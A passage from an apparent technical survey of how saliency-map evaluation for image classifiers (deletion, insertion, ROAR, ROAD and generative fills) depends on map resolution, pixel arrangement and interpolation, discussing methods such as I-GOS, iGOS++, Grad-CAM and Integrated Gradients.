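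Grad-CAM and RISE were not scored on the same grid. Grad-CAM's insertion score is 0.088 higher than RISE's, but I-GOS gains almost as much (0.079) just by moving from RISE's grid to Grad-CAM's. RISE's deletion score is 0.048 lower than Grad-CAM's, and I-GOS improves by more than twice that when it moves the other way. These scores therefore don't show which of the two methods finds the model's evidence better.

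Integrated Gradients has a deletion score 0.077 better than Grad-CAM's, a gap that a difference in resolution could easily produce. But its insertion score is 0.360 worse, which is more than four times the change in I-GOS and more than three times the change in Mask. Unless Integrated Gradients is far more sensitive to the grid than those methods, most of that second gap must have another cause. Qi and colleagues think its maps contain many pixels unrelated to the classification.

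The maps in the 224×224 column still differ in effective resolution, which is much lower for RISE than for Integrated Gradients. RISE has the better insertion score, and Integrated Gradients has the better deletion score. Coarse and fine versions of I-GOS differ in the same way. Testing each map on its own grid accounts for how many values the map has, but not for how smoothly they vary.

The I-GOS row also does not isolate the effect of resolution, because each column comes from a new search. Qi and colleagues kept the penalty weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fixed among experiments on the same grid, but may have used different weights on different grids. The map behind a coarser entry therefore solves a different problem, and may not look like a coarser copy of the finest map.

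### Other networks and methods

The VGG19 results mostly follow the same pattern. As the grid coarsens from 224×224 to 14×14, the coarsest tested on that network, I-GOS's deletion score rises from 0.034 to 0.121 and its insertion score from 0.525 to 0.639. But its insertion score at 112×112 is 0.515, slightly lower than at 224×224.

Excitation BP, which passes a signal backwards from the class score through the network's strongest connections, was also scored at several resolutions on VGG19. It does not search for a mask, but its scores move in the same directions as those of I-GOS and Mask. Its deletion score rises by 0.029 from 224×224 to 14×14, compared with 0.088 for I-GOS and 0.127 for Mask, so subtracting the same amount from every method's score would not correct for resolution.

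Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, found the same trend over a much narrower range of grids. Their method hides random sets of square tiles and measures how strongly the output depends on whether each tile is visible. They tested MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Going from a 6×6 to a 10×10 grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340, averaged over 27 runs with different sampling settings. They used a black baseline, so the trend is not limited to blurred baselines.

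### Why the scores move with the grid

Qi and colleagues attribute the higher insertion scores on coarse grids to context. Each step on a coarse grid restores a larger piece of the image, so the classifier may receive a whole eye and the fur around it. On a fine grid, the first 1,024 pixels restored could be scattered over the entire animal. They conclude that an insertion score a few percentage points lower at a high resolution doesn't necessarily mean the map is worse.

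Deletion favours fine grids for a related reason. A fine mask can break up an object without covering it. Qi and colleagues give the example of daddy longlegs, which have very long, thin legs. One version of their method appeared to cut through each leg, which lowered the classifier's confidence with few pixels removed. A 7×7 mask has to remove whole 32×32-pixel blocks to cut the same legs.

Redundant evidence probably adds to this advantage. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the group behind I-GOS, reports that about 30% of ImageNet images have more than one small region that is enough for a confident prediction. In a photograph of a school bus, the classifier remained confident when only the highlighted part was visible and also when that part was hidden. Deletion has to disable every such region to lower the probability. A fine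 mask can do this by damaging each region slightly, but a coarse mask has to remove whole cells from each.

The spacing of the points on the curve is a smaller matter than it looks. On a 7×7 grid, the curve moves in steps of at least 1/49 of the image, or 2.04%, compared with the steps of 0.45% that Englebert and colleagues use. If the true curve only falls, it stays between the heights of the two neighbouring points, so the straight line between them can be wrong by at most half of the rectangle they span. Adding up these halves over $K$ equal steps gives

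$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{p_0 - p_K}{2K}.$$

For 49 steps and a probability that falls from 1 to 0, the limit is 1/98, or about 0.010. This is less than a tenth of the change in I-GOS's deletion score and about an eighth of the change in its insertion score. The limit is only a guide because real curves do not always move in one direction. For example, a restored region may contain features of another class and temporarily lower the probability of the right one. Still, the limit suggests that most of the change comes from which pixels the test removes together.

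### Adversarial masks

An adversarial mask lowers the class score by making the image unnatural, without hiding what the model normally relies on. It resembles an adversarial example, an image altered by tiny changes chosen to make a classifier fail. Such a mask gets a very good deletion score but explains little. Its insertion score is usually poor, because the pixels it selects are of little use to the classifier on their own. In one failure shown by Qi and colleagues, the insertion curve hardly moved until the test had restored almost the entire image.

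*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes the problem as especially severe at high resolution, where the search has many more values to adjust and can more easily find a destructive pattern. A 224×224 mask has 1,024 times as many values as a 7×7 mask.

I-GOS has several defences. The blurred baseline avoids the artificial edges that a black or grey fill would create, the total-variation penalty discourages scattered cells, and the random noise makes it harder to exploit a pattern that works only for one exact set of pixel values. Qi and colleagues removed the last two in turn, using VGG19 (scores again to three decimals):

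| Version of I-GOS | 224×224, deletion / insertion | 28×28, deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 / 0.525 | 0.090 / 0.570 |
| No total-variation penalty | 0.031 / 0.371 | 0.084 / 0.518 |
| No noise | 0.056 / 0.419 | 0.087 / 0.563 |

Removing the total-variation penalty lowered the insertion score by 0.153 on the fine grid and 0.052 on the coarser one, while deletion improved slightly on both, as would be expected if the penalty had been suppressing adversarial masks. Removing the noise lowered insertion by 0.105 at 224×224 but by only 0.007 at 28×28. In the daddy longlegs picture, the version with noise highlighted the whole legs instead of cutting through them.

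Removing the noise worsened the deletion score at 224×224 from 0.034 to 0.056. If noise only prevented adversarial masks, removing it should have left the score unchanged or improved it, so noise apparently also helps the search find effective masks of any kind.

The ablations also show how much the effect of resolution depends on the search. The complete method's insertion score falls by 0.046 between 28×28 and 224×224. The drop is 0.147 without the total-variation penalty and 0.144 without noise. All three cases use the same two grids and the same test, so a fixed disadvantage of small removal units cannot explain why leaving out either component roughly triples the drop.

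Stronger penalties can move scores in the same directions as a coarser grid. On a 28×28 grid, multiplying both penalty weights by 100 raised I-GOS's deletion score from 0.083 to 0.090 and its insertion score from 0.542 to 0.570. With Mask, the same change raised the deletion score but lowered the insertion score, so this is not a general rule.

### A finer grid does not lower the best attainable score

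A pixel ranking can score as well as a good ranking of large cells, even though insertion scores on fine grids are low. This is an inference from the definition of the scores, and Qi and colleagues do not make the argument themselves.

Take any ranking of the 49 cells of a 7×7 grid. Turn it into a ranking of pixels by listing all 1,024 pixels of the first cell in any order, then all the pixels of the second cell, and so on. Let $a_k$ be the class probability after the test has restored $k$ cells, and $b_j$ the probability after it has restored $j$ pixels. After $1{,}024k$ pixels, exactly the first $k$ cells are visible, so

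$$b_{1024k} = a_k \qquad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, 49.$$

The pixel ranking produces all 49 of the altered images that the cell ranking produces. If the test records the probability only for those images, the two rankings have the same score. This is true of the best cell ranking too, so the best pixel ranking must score at least as well. The same reasoning applies to deletion and to every pair of neighbouring grids in the ResNet-50 table, because each cell of the coarser grid contains a whole number of cells of the finer one.

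If the test also records the probability at points inside a cell, the scores can differ a little. For a curve that only rises or only falls, the earlier bound limits the difference to about 0.010.

Rewritten as rankings of 224×224 pixels, I-GOS's 7×7 maps should have an insertion score of roughly 0.66. The search at 224×224 reached 0.585, which implies that better rankings existed than the ones it found. Larger pieces give the classifier more context, as Qi and colleagues say, but a pixel ranking can provide the same context by keeping neighbouring pixels together.

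One plausible reason I-GOS missed such rankings is that its objective doesn't include insertion, so its search doesn't favor them. Another is that the search runs only slightly longer on the larger problem, averaging 5.6 seconds at 7×7 and 6.1 seconds at 224×224.

The argument is exact only if cells have hard edges. Qi and colleagues also enlarged the masks bilinearly during the test, so pixels near the border of a restored cell mix the original and the baseline. With standard bilinear interpolation, restoring one cell in the middle of a 7×7 grid affects a 64×64-pixel area. This cell counts as 2% of the image in the test, although it reveals traces of the original in about 8%. A ranking that switches single pixels fully on or off cannot reproduce those soft borders. Some of the coarse grid's advantage on insertion may come from them, but how much is unclear from the published scores.

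### Searching for insertion as well as deletion

If the insertion scores at high resolution were low mainly because I-GOS wasn't looking for insertion, a method that does look for it should lose less as the grid gets finer. Khorram, Lawson and Li developed such a method in *iGOS++* (2020). It uses one mask for deletion, $M_d$, another for insertion, $M_i$, and their cell-by-cell product $M = M_d \odot M_i$ as the final map. Apart from the penalties, it minimises

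$$h(M_d) - h(1-M_i) + h(M) - h(1-M).$$

The first term rewards a deletion mask that lowers the class score. In the second term, $1-M_i$ reverses the insertion mask so that only the selected cells are visible, and the minus sign rewards a high class score for what remains. The last two terms apply both criteria to the combined mask.

The method also has a new smoothness penalty, bilateral total variation:

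$$\text{BTV}(M) = \sum_u e^{-\nabla x(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla M(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta.$$

Here $\nabla x(u)$ is the change in the image at position $u$, $\nabla M(u)$ is the change in the mask, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are settings. Where neighbouring pixels have similar colours, the exponential is close to 1, so a change in the mask is heavily penalized. At a strong edge it is close to 0, so the mask can change with almost no penalty. This discourages masks with holes scattered across a uniform surface, such as a single part of an object.

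On ResNet-50, *iGOS++* reports insertion scores of 0.7332 at 7×7, 0.7284 at 28×28 and 0.7261 at 224×224. The scores on the coarsest and finest grids differ by 0.007, compared with 0.079 for I-GOS. iGOS++ also scores higher than I-GOS on all three grids, with the largest improvements on the finer ones. In an extreme example from Khorram and colleagues' poster for the method, the classifier was 99.2% confident with the top 6% of pixels from the iGOS++ map visible, and 1.4% confident with the top 6% from the I-GOS map.

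This supports the nesting argument, since it shows that a small removal unit doesn't have to mean a low insertion score. The support is weaker on VGG19, where iGOS++'s insertion score falls from 0.706 at 14×14 to 0.654 at 224×224. That drop of 0.052 is a little under half of I-GOS's drop between the same grids. The nesting argument implies that, apart from the effect of soft borders, some pixel rankings must score about as well as the 14×14 maps, but even a search that optimizes for insertion did not find them.

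iGOS++ changed both the objective and the smoothness penalty, so the insertion terms alone do not explain the improvement. Using two separate masks seems to matter less. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted iGOS++ to models that give text answers to questions about images. For one of these models, using a single mask instead changed the deletion and insertion scores by less than 0.02 on each of three sets of questions, and cut the average time per image from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds.

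The 7×7 scores are not the best possible either. With only 49 cells, a more thorough search is practical. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a beam search for small sets of cells that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. The search builds up sets step by step and keeps several promising candidates at each stage. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet images, about 80% had such a set covering no more than a fifth of the image, and the beam search found small sets considerably more often than I-GOS or Grad-CAM did. So the nearly flat insertion scores of iGOS++ on ResNet-50 reflect what one search achieved on each grid. The best attainable scores could still differ between grids, though the nesting argument limits which way they could differ.

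### Which score to trust

Researchers who have noticed the conflict between deletion and insertion scores disagree about which matters more. Novello and colleagues prefer deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline that may affect the result. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* argues that insertion is much more important, because changing a few pixels can produce an excellent deletion score without explaining anything. Both concerns are reasonable, but the choice of score also affects how maps of different resolutions rank, since deletion tends to favour fine, sharp maps and insertion tends to favour coarse or smooth ones.

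Novello and colleagues report that on ResNet-50 their method had a deletion score of 0.105 and an insertion score of 0.481, compared with 0.114 and 0.554 for RISE. They attribute RISE's better insertion score to its more spread-out maps, and their own better deletion score to sharper maps.

A clear win on both deletion and insertion is harder to explain by resolution, since changing the grid usually improves one score and worsens the other. Xing and colleagues compared their version of iGOS++ with Grad-CAM on three vision-language models and four sets of questions, and their method won on both scores in all twelve cases. They rescaled the scores using the model's outputs for the original and baseline images. For LLaVA-1.5 on one question set, their method scored 0.292 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.689 for Grad-CAM, and 0.953 on insertion, where higher is better, against 0.372.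 The grid alone is unlikely to explain such large differences on both scores. But some of the lead comes from optimisation, because their method searches for masks that do well at deletion and insertion, and Grad-CAM does not.

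## Why scattered pixels and solid blocks affect a model differently

Removing a pixel from a classifier's input takes away any evidence the pixel held. It also makes the picture less like the photographs in the training set, which researchers call distribution shift. A classifier can behave erratically on such pictures, so a falling deletion curve doesn't show how much of the fall comes from lost evidence.

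The size of the shift depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. Suppose a test blacks out 1,024 pixels, about 2% of a 224×224 image. Each filter in VGG16's first layer covers 3×3 pixels. If the black pixels form a 32×32 block, a filter covers a mixture of black and original pixels at only 256 positions, all along the block's border. If the black pixels are so spread out that no filter position includes two of them, a filter covers a mixture at 9,216 positions, 36 times as many. Each mixed position is likely to contain a sharp edge that was not in the photograph. Full-resolution methods tend to remove scattered pixels and CAMs remove blocks, so they cause different amounts of shift even when they remove the same share of the image.

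### Isolated and adjoining pixels

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran pixel flipping on ImageNet validation images with six saliency methods and a random ranking. They filled the removed pixels with zeros in one version of the test and with random noise in another. At the start of the test, the random ranking lowered the class score quickly compared with the saliency maps, although it contains no information about the model and should lower the score more slowly than any of them. This advantage faded as the share of removed pixels grew.

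The plain gradient, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation always did better than Grad-CAM, Excitation BP and Linear Approximation. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation are variants of the gradient that discard negative signals on the way back through the network. The three better methods remove isolated pixels, as a random ranking does, while the other three remove adjacent ones.

The first three methods may find better evidence. To check, Wang and Wang took the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and removed a random $n$ of them. This is random removal if $N$ is the whole image, and ordinary Grad-CAM removal if $N = n$. For values in between, the removed pixels are scattered but stay inside the region that Grad-CAM chose. On average, a fraction $n/N$ of them are also in Grad-CAM's top $n$. The experiment used values of $N$ from 15,000 to 30,000, so if 9,000 pixels were removed, this average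 overlap would be 60% at the smallest $N$ and 30% at the largest.

Scattered removal inside the region lowered the score faster than Grad-CAM's own order or random removal over the whole image, so both scatter and location matter. The lead over Grad-CAM was largest when about half of the region was gone, but that is not very informative, because the two orders have removed the same pixels at $n = 0$ and $n = N$, where the gap must be zero.

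Wang and Wang acknowledge that the control is limited, because changing the location, isolation or number of removed pixels always changes at least one of the others. Removing a random half of an 18,000-pixel region damages the whole region, while removing Grad-CAM's top 9,000 pixels leaves the other half intact. If the evidence is redundant, the wider damage could lower the score more, even without any distribution shift.

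Changing only the fill gives cleaner evidence. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then removed the top 10% of pixels as ranked by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. Accuracy fell to 44.1% when they filled the gaps with the mean colour, but only to 67.7% when they estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours. The estimate uses only the remaining pixels, so it cannot restore lost evidence. The difference of 23.6 percentage points therefore reflects how badly the classifier copes with mean-coloured gaps.

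### What the outline of a hole reveals

Solid blocks cause a different problem, because removing one can leave the object's outline visible. Suppose a map marks a whole bird and the test paints over it in grey. The picture now contains a grey patch in the shape of a bird. A classifier that recognises the outline may still answer correctly, and the map then gets a poor deletion score even though it was accurate.

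Rong and colleagues call this class information leakage. In their simplest example, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the position of the hole then gives away the answer. They describe the effect with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, then

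$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is all the information the altered image gives about the class. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what a test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel has the same unusual colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and nothing is subtracted from the second.

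To measure how much class information the masks leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network predicted the right class almost 80% of the time. They tested only methods that score every pixel separately, so the experiment does not measure how much a CAM's mask would reveal. A 7×7 grid can't follow an outline closely, but it can still reveal an object's position and rough size.

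Leakage is most serious when a new classifier is trained on the altered images, because the classifier can learn which outlines go with which class. The leakage then raises accuracy in both removal orders, which makes a map look worse under MoRF and better under LeRF.

### Blurred fills

The mildest way to avoid the artificial edges of a grey or black fill is to blur the pixels instead. This helps most with isolated pixels. When a large block is blurred, its broad colours remain, and the model may still use them as evidence.

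The choice between blur and grey can matter a great deal. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) introduces SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve a model's output. On ten images, the selected pixels gave an average class probability of 0.682 on grey and 0.934 on a strongly blurred copy of the image. For one picture of a spaniel, the probability rose from 0.341 to 0.932. SEAMS uses blur during its search, which probably explains some of the gain. The rest could come from avoiding the edges that grey creates around the selected pixels, or from evidence that survives the blur. The two probabilities alone are not enough to separate these effects.

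### Retraining the classifier

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a more drastic remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). The test removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. The new classifier has trained on images with gaps, so the gaps cause no distribution shift. However, the test takes a lot of compute because each method needs new classifiers for each share removed, and the original experiments trained five every time. Another weakness is that when the same evidence appears in several places, accuracy may not fall until the test has removed every copy.

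When a classifier is retrained on the altered images, removing solid blocks lowers its accuracy far more than removing scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, applied ROAR to photographs of 200 bird species using two rankings that ignore the model, one that removed random pixels and one that removed a single random rectangle. The table gives the retrained classifier's accuracy in per cent.

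| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

The classifier can learn to recognise most of the birds with 90% of the pixels missing if the remaining pixels are spread evenly across the photograph. A rectangle covering half the photograph, however, may hide the whole bird. The rectangle is placed at random, so its position does not indicate the species.

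The same pattern appears among real saliency maps. Song and colleagues measured the total variation of each method's masks, which is low for solid shapes and high for scattered pixels. A linear fit of accuracy after retraining to total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences among methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. The random rectangles show that shape alone can produce a large advantage, though smoother maps might also be better.

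It is also unclear whether ROAR measures what the original classifier relied on, since that classifier takes no part in the final step. In an example adapted from a counterexample by Song and colleagues, each image has two independent pixels, and the label always equals the first. A map that always ranks the first pixel higher gets the best possible ROAR score, even if the original model relied on the second.

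Retraining probably also changes how methods rank. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which Grad-CAM was among the best methods. When pixels were removed in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. Guided Backpropagation had beaten Grad-CAM in Wang and Wang's test without retraining. The two experiments used different images, so the comparison is loose, but the ranking changed in the direction the random rectangles would suggest.

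### Filling gaps from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues wanted a fill that would both reduce the shift and hide the mask. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), keeps the original classifier and assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

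The test uses one such equation for each missing pixel, inserts the values of the remaining pixels, and solves the equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels as exact averages. This procedure is called noisy linear imputation.

When ROAD fills in an isolated pixel, all eight neighbours are known, so its estimate is usually close to the original. In the middle of a large block, no neighbour is known, so the equations depend on one another and their solution is a smooth blend of the colours around the border. ROAD therefore nearly restores scattered pixels but replaces a solid block with a featureless patch.

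ROAD's fill changed the rankings on CIFAR-10. With retraining and a mean-coloured fill, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the best of four variants under LeRF and the worst under MoRF, but with ROAD's fill it was the best under both. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between LeRF and MoRF rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may explain much of the earlier disagreement. That is plausible for the retrained classifiers, but the original classifier could not learn the mask shapes, so the higher correlation without retraining is probably due more to the smaller shift.

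ROAD's fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 under MoRF and 0.94 under LeRF, and skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The gain in consistency was only partial on Food-101, a set of larger photographs, where the agreement between MoRF and LeRF improved with retraining but fell slightly without it.

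Trędowicz and colleagues show that ROAD still depends strongly on the arrangement of pixels. They kept 10% of each image, let ROAD fill in the rest, and measured the class probability on a small vision transformer. A random scatter of pixels kept 51.6%, because the fill could rebuild a rough version of the whole picture, while a solid box in the centre kept 13.5%. Neither selection uses the model, yet the random scatter kept far more than the top pixels from Integrated Gradients (28.3%).

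They also compared ten methods on a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, with two fills. Five of the methods appear below. LeGrad is a method for transformers that scores whole patches. Higher scores are better under LeRF, and lower scores are better under MoRF.

| Method | Mean-colour fill, LeRF | ROAD, LeRF | ROAD, MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
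| LeGrad | 56.4 | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| Input×Gradient | 41.7 | 79.6 | 55.1 |

Under LeRF, changing the fill moved Integrated Gradients from eighth of ten to first, and LeGrad from fourth to eighth. Under ROAD's MoRF test, LeGrad tied for the best score and Integrated Gradients came sixth. These rankings are consistent with ROAD's ability to rebuild an image from scattered pixels, which helps a fine map when the test keeps the map's top pixels and hurts it when the test removes them.

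But the arrangement of pixels can't explain everything. SmoothGrad also scores every pixel, yet it came last in ROAD's LeRF test. Trędowicz and colleagues point to another advantage of methods such as Integrated Gradients, which can give pixels negative values. These pixels count against the class, and LeRF removes them first, which can raise the class's probability.

The difference between the LeRF and MoRF scores offsets some of the effect of arrangement, because it would average zero for a random order of either pixels or blocks. Domeniconi and colleagues include ROAD's version of this difference in a composite metric called ARCC. In the table above, the difference is 48.8 for iGOS++, 48.1 for LeGrad, 40.5 for SEAMS and 31.9 for Integrated Gradients.

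### Repainting with generative models

Generative models can fill holes more convincingly. Rong and colleagues tried one on CIFAR-10 and found that it produced the most natural-looking pictures of the three fill methods. But it sometimes invented features, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and it left artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. The researchers preferred the simpler average.

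*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) tests saliency maps with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts. Stable Diffusion repaints the 10% to 50% of the image that the map ranks highest, using the name of the classifier's second choice as the prompt. If the classifier then switches to that class, the map earns points. It earns more if a second map, made by the same method for the repainted image, highlights the repainted area or places that already supported the second class.

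On all three convolutional networks, the top-ranked method depended on how the removed pixels were filled. SmoothGrad came first when the fill was a deletion value, blur or the mean colour, and Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, came first with repainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefited from its scattered pixels, which cause more distribution shift.

But repainting also changed the size of the pieces. Stable Diffusion handles isolated pixels poorly, so the test first averages each map over patches of 16×16 pixels. The resulting 14×14 grid is still finer than Grad-CAM's 7×7 map on ResNet-50, but it loses most of SmoothGrad's detail. A connected area may also give Stable Diffusion more room to paint a convincing object. So the new ranking doesn't show how SmoothGrad would score if only the fill had changed.

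Repainting did separate saliency maps from random ones more clearly on those networks. Cohen and colleagues rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the difference between the average method's score and a random ranking's. On ResNet-50, the difference was 0.22 with the mean colour, 0.26 with deletion, 0.43 with blur and 0.49 with repainting. On a vision transformer, blur did slightly better than repainting, at 0.59 against 0.57. The repainting test can only use classes that Stable Diffusion draws recognisably, which were 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for ResNet-50.

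### The right answer by a different route

Blur, retraining and better fills all concern the altered picture. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) ask whether the classifier recovers its prediction through the same internal features it used for the original image. They use the term "pathway rerouting" for cases where it recovers the prediction through different features.

One method deliberately exploits the insertion score by optimising the insertion curve directly. It searches for five masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, with each mask contained in the next larger one, and averages them into a map with one value per pixel. On ResNet-50 its insertion score was 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but its maps were fragmented and noisy. They resemble the adversarial masks that I-GOS has to guard against, except that those exploit deletion instead of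 insertion.

For the main check, Zhang and McMillan ran the original image through the network and switched off feature maps in the last convolutional block one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with the same feature maps switched off:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with those feature maps off}}{\text{ordinary insertion score}}.$$

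A low $\rho$ means that the score from the inserted pixels depends on the features behind the original prediction. On ResNet-50, $\rho$ was 0.433 for Grad-CAM and 0.822 for the optimised maps, so the optimised maps kept most of their insertion score without those features. Switching off the same number of random feature maps left the scores almost unchanged. In a separate test, optimisation starting from a black picture still made ResNet-50 predict the requested class in 97.1% of cases.

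These results show that insertion can also reward a map that explains little, which weakens the argument that it is safer than deletion because deletion is easy to game. Using both scores would have given some warning, since the optimised maps had a deletion score of 0.207 on ResNet-50, clearly worse than Grad-CAM's 0.139.

Zhang and McMillan also compared the network's internal activations during the insertion test with those for the original image. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. On ResNet-50, the similarity was 0.708 for Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM), 0.592 for the optimised maps and 0.485 for Integrated Gradients. Scattered pixels may well push the network further from its usual state than solid regions do. But the low value for Integrated Gradients could also mean that its partial images contain little the network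 can recognise, since its insertion score was only 0.154.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any search step that would move an internal activation further from its value for the original image. Its strictest version reduced $\rho$ on ResNet-50 to 0.422 and the success rate on black pictures to 0.1%. Removing the rerouting also removed most of the lead over Grad-CAM, as the insertion score fell from 0.849 to 0.590.

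The check also has limits. Switching off feature maps may put the network in an unnatural state, and there is no value of $\rho$ above which a map counts as unfaithful. On a vision transformer, a version of the check that hides patches did not separate the optimised maps from those of two established methods. Zhang and McMillan used plain and blurred fills. They suggest that ROAD's fill might limit rerouting but did not test this.

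## What resizing and smoothing do to the scores

Most papers handle differences in resolution by enlarging every coarse map to the size of the image and then ranking single pixels, so the test can remove the same number of pixels per step for every method. Enlarging a map adds values but no information, and the interpolation method determines much of the pixel order. Smoothing removes fine detail from full-resolution maps and can raise their scores considerably.

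### The shared pixel grid in current work

*Learn to Rank* defines a saliency map as an array with one value per pixel, and sorts all of those values to compute its versions of deletion and insertion. Many of the methods it compares on vision transformers score whole patches, so their maps have to be enlarged first. Trędowicz and colleagues optimise their own masks at full image resolution and compare them with patch-level maps such as LeGrad's.

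*FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, also ranks single pixels. Its maps start with three values per pixel, one for each colour, and it keeps the largest absolute value. A pixel with the values 1, −5 and 2 therefore scores 5 and outranks one with 3, 3 and 3, even if the −5 counts against the class. Grad-CAM's ReLU would set such negative evidence to zero, and the shared grid doesn't remove such differences between methods.

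### Enlarging a 2×2 map

Take a map with the values 16 and 8 in its top row and 4 and 0 in its bottom row, and enlarge it to 4×4 pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each value into a 2×2 block. Bilinear interpolation mixes the values of neighbouring cells according to distance:

$$
\text{nearest: }\begin{pmatrix}16&16&8&8\\16&16&8&8\\4&4&0&0\\4&4&0&0\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{bilinear: }\begin{pmatrix}16&14&10&8\\13&11.25&7.75&6\\7&5.75&3.25&2\\4&3&1&0\end{pmatrix}
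$$

The 14 in the bilinear version, for example, is three-quarters of 16 plus a quarter of 8. Pixels on the outer edge lie beyond the last cell centres, so they have no neighbour on that side to mix with.

The nearest-neighbour version has four groups of four tied pixels. A deletion test that removes one pixel at a time must put the four 16s in some order. That order depends on the sorting routine rather than the map, and the routine might break ties by position from the top left or at random.

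The bilinear version has no ties, but the order within each cell comes from the interpolation, not the model. In the top-left cell, the 14 ranks above the 13 only because the cell to the right has a higher value than the cell below. Swapping those two neighbours' values would also swap the 14 and the 13, although the network's value for the top-left cell would still be 16. Interpolation can also rank a pixel from a lower-valued cell above one from a higher-valued cell. One pixel in the bottom-left cell, whose value is 4, gets a 7, while one in the top-right cell, whose value is 8, gets a 6.

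Interpolating a map means assuming that importance changes gradually across the image. This may often be reasonable, because the pixels of an object tend to lie together. But if the evidence in a cell is a small eye at its left edge and the higher-valued neighbour is on the right, the test removes the wrong side of the cell first.

### Ties and blobs at full size

Enlarging a 7×7 map to 224×224 pixels by nearest neighbour turns each cell into a block of 1,024 pixels with the same score. If the test removes 224 pixels per step and breaks ties by position, the first step removes the top seven rows of the highest-ranked cell. If it breaks ties at random, the first step removes 224 pixels scattered across the cell, which affects a classifier differently from removing a solid strip.

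Both orders have removed the same pixels each time a whole cell is finished. If both probability curves only fall, the area between them over each cell is at most the drop in probability across that cell times 1/49, the cell's share of the horizontal axis. The drops add up to at most 1, so the two deletion scores can differ by at most 1/49, or about 0.020. This limit is small compared with the changes between grids, but larger than the gaps of 0.007 and 0.011 between I-GOS and Grad-CAM at 7×7. Scattered holes could push the probability below its value for the finished cell, in which case the limit would not hold.

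Bilinear interpolation leaves some ties as well. With the usual convention, values stay constant beyond the outermost cell centres, so the 16×16 pixels in each corner of the image tie. Grad-CAM's ReLU can also leave large areas at exactly zero. The pixels in these areas come last in the ranking, where their order usually matters less.

Interpolation also changes the shape of what the test removes. Suppose one cell in the middle of a 7×7 map is positive and all the others are zero. If $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the cell's centre, measured in cell widths, the enlarged map has the value

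$$(1-|u|)(1-|v|)$$

up to a distance of one cell width in either direction, and zero elsewhere. Its top 1,024 pixels have the same area as the cell but form a rounded diamond. About 12% of them lie outside the cell, and the test leaves the cell's own corners for later.

Some methods produce ties before any enlargement. The regression that Danese and colleagues use to score patches gives many of them the same value, often zero, so it cannot rank the whole image. They break these ties with a second estimate,

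$$a = \frac{\hat s}{\max|\hat s|} + 0.15\,\frac{d}{\max|d|},$$

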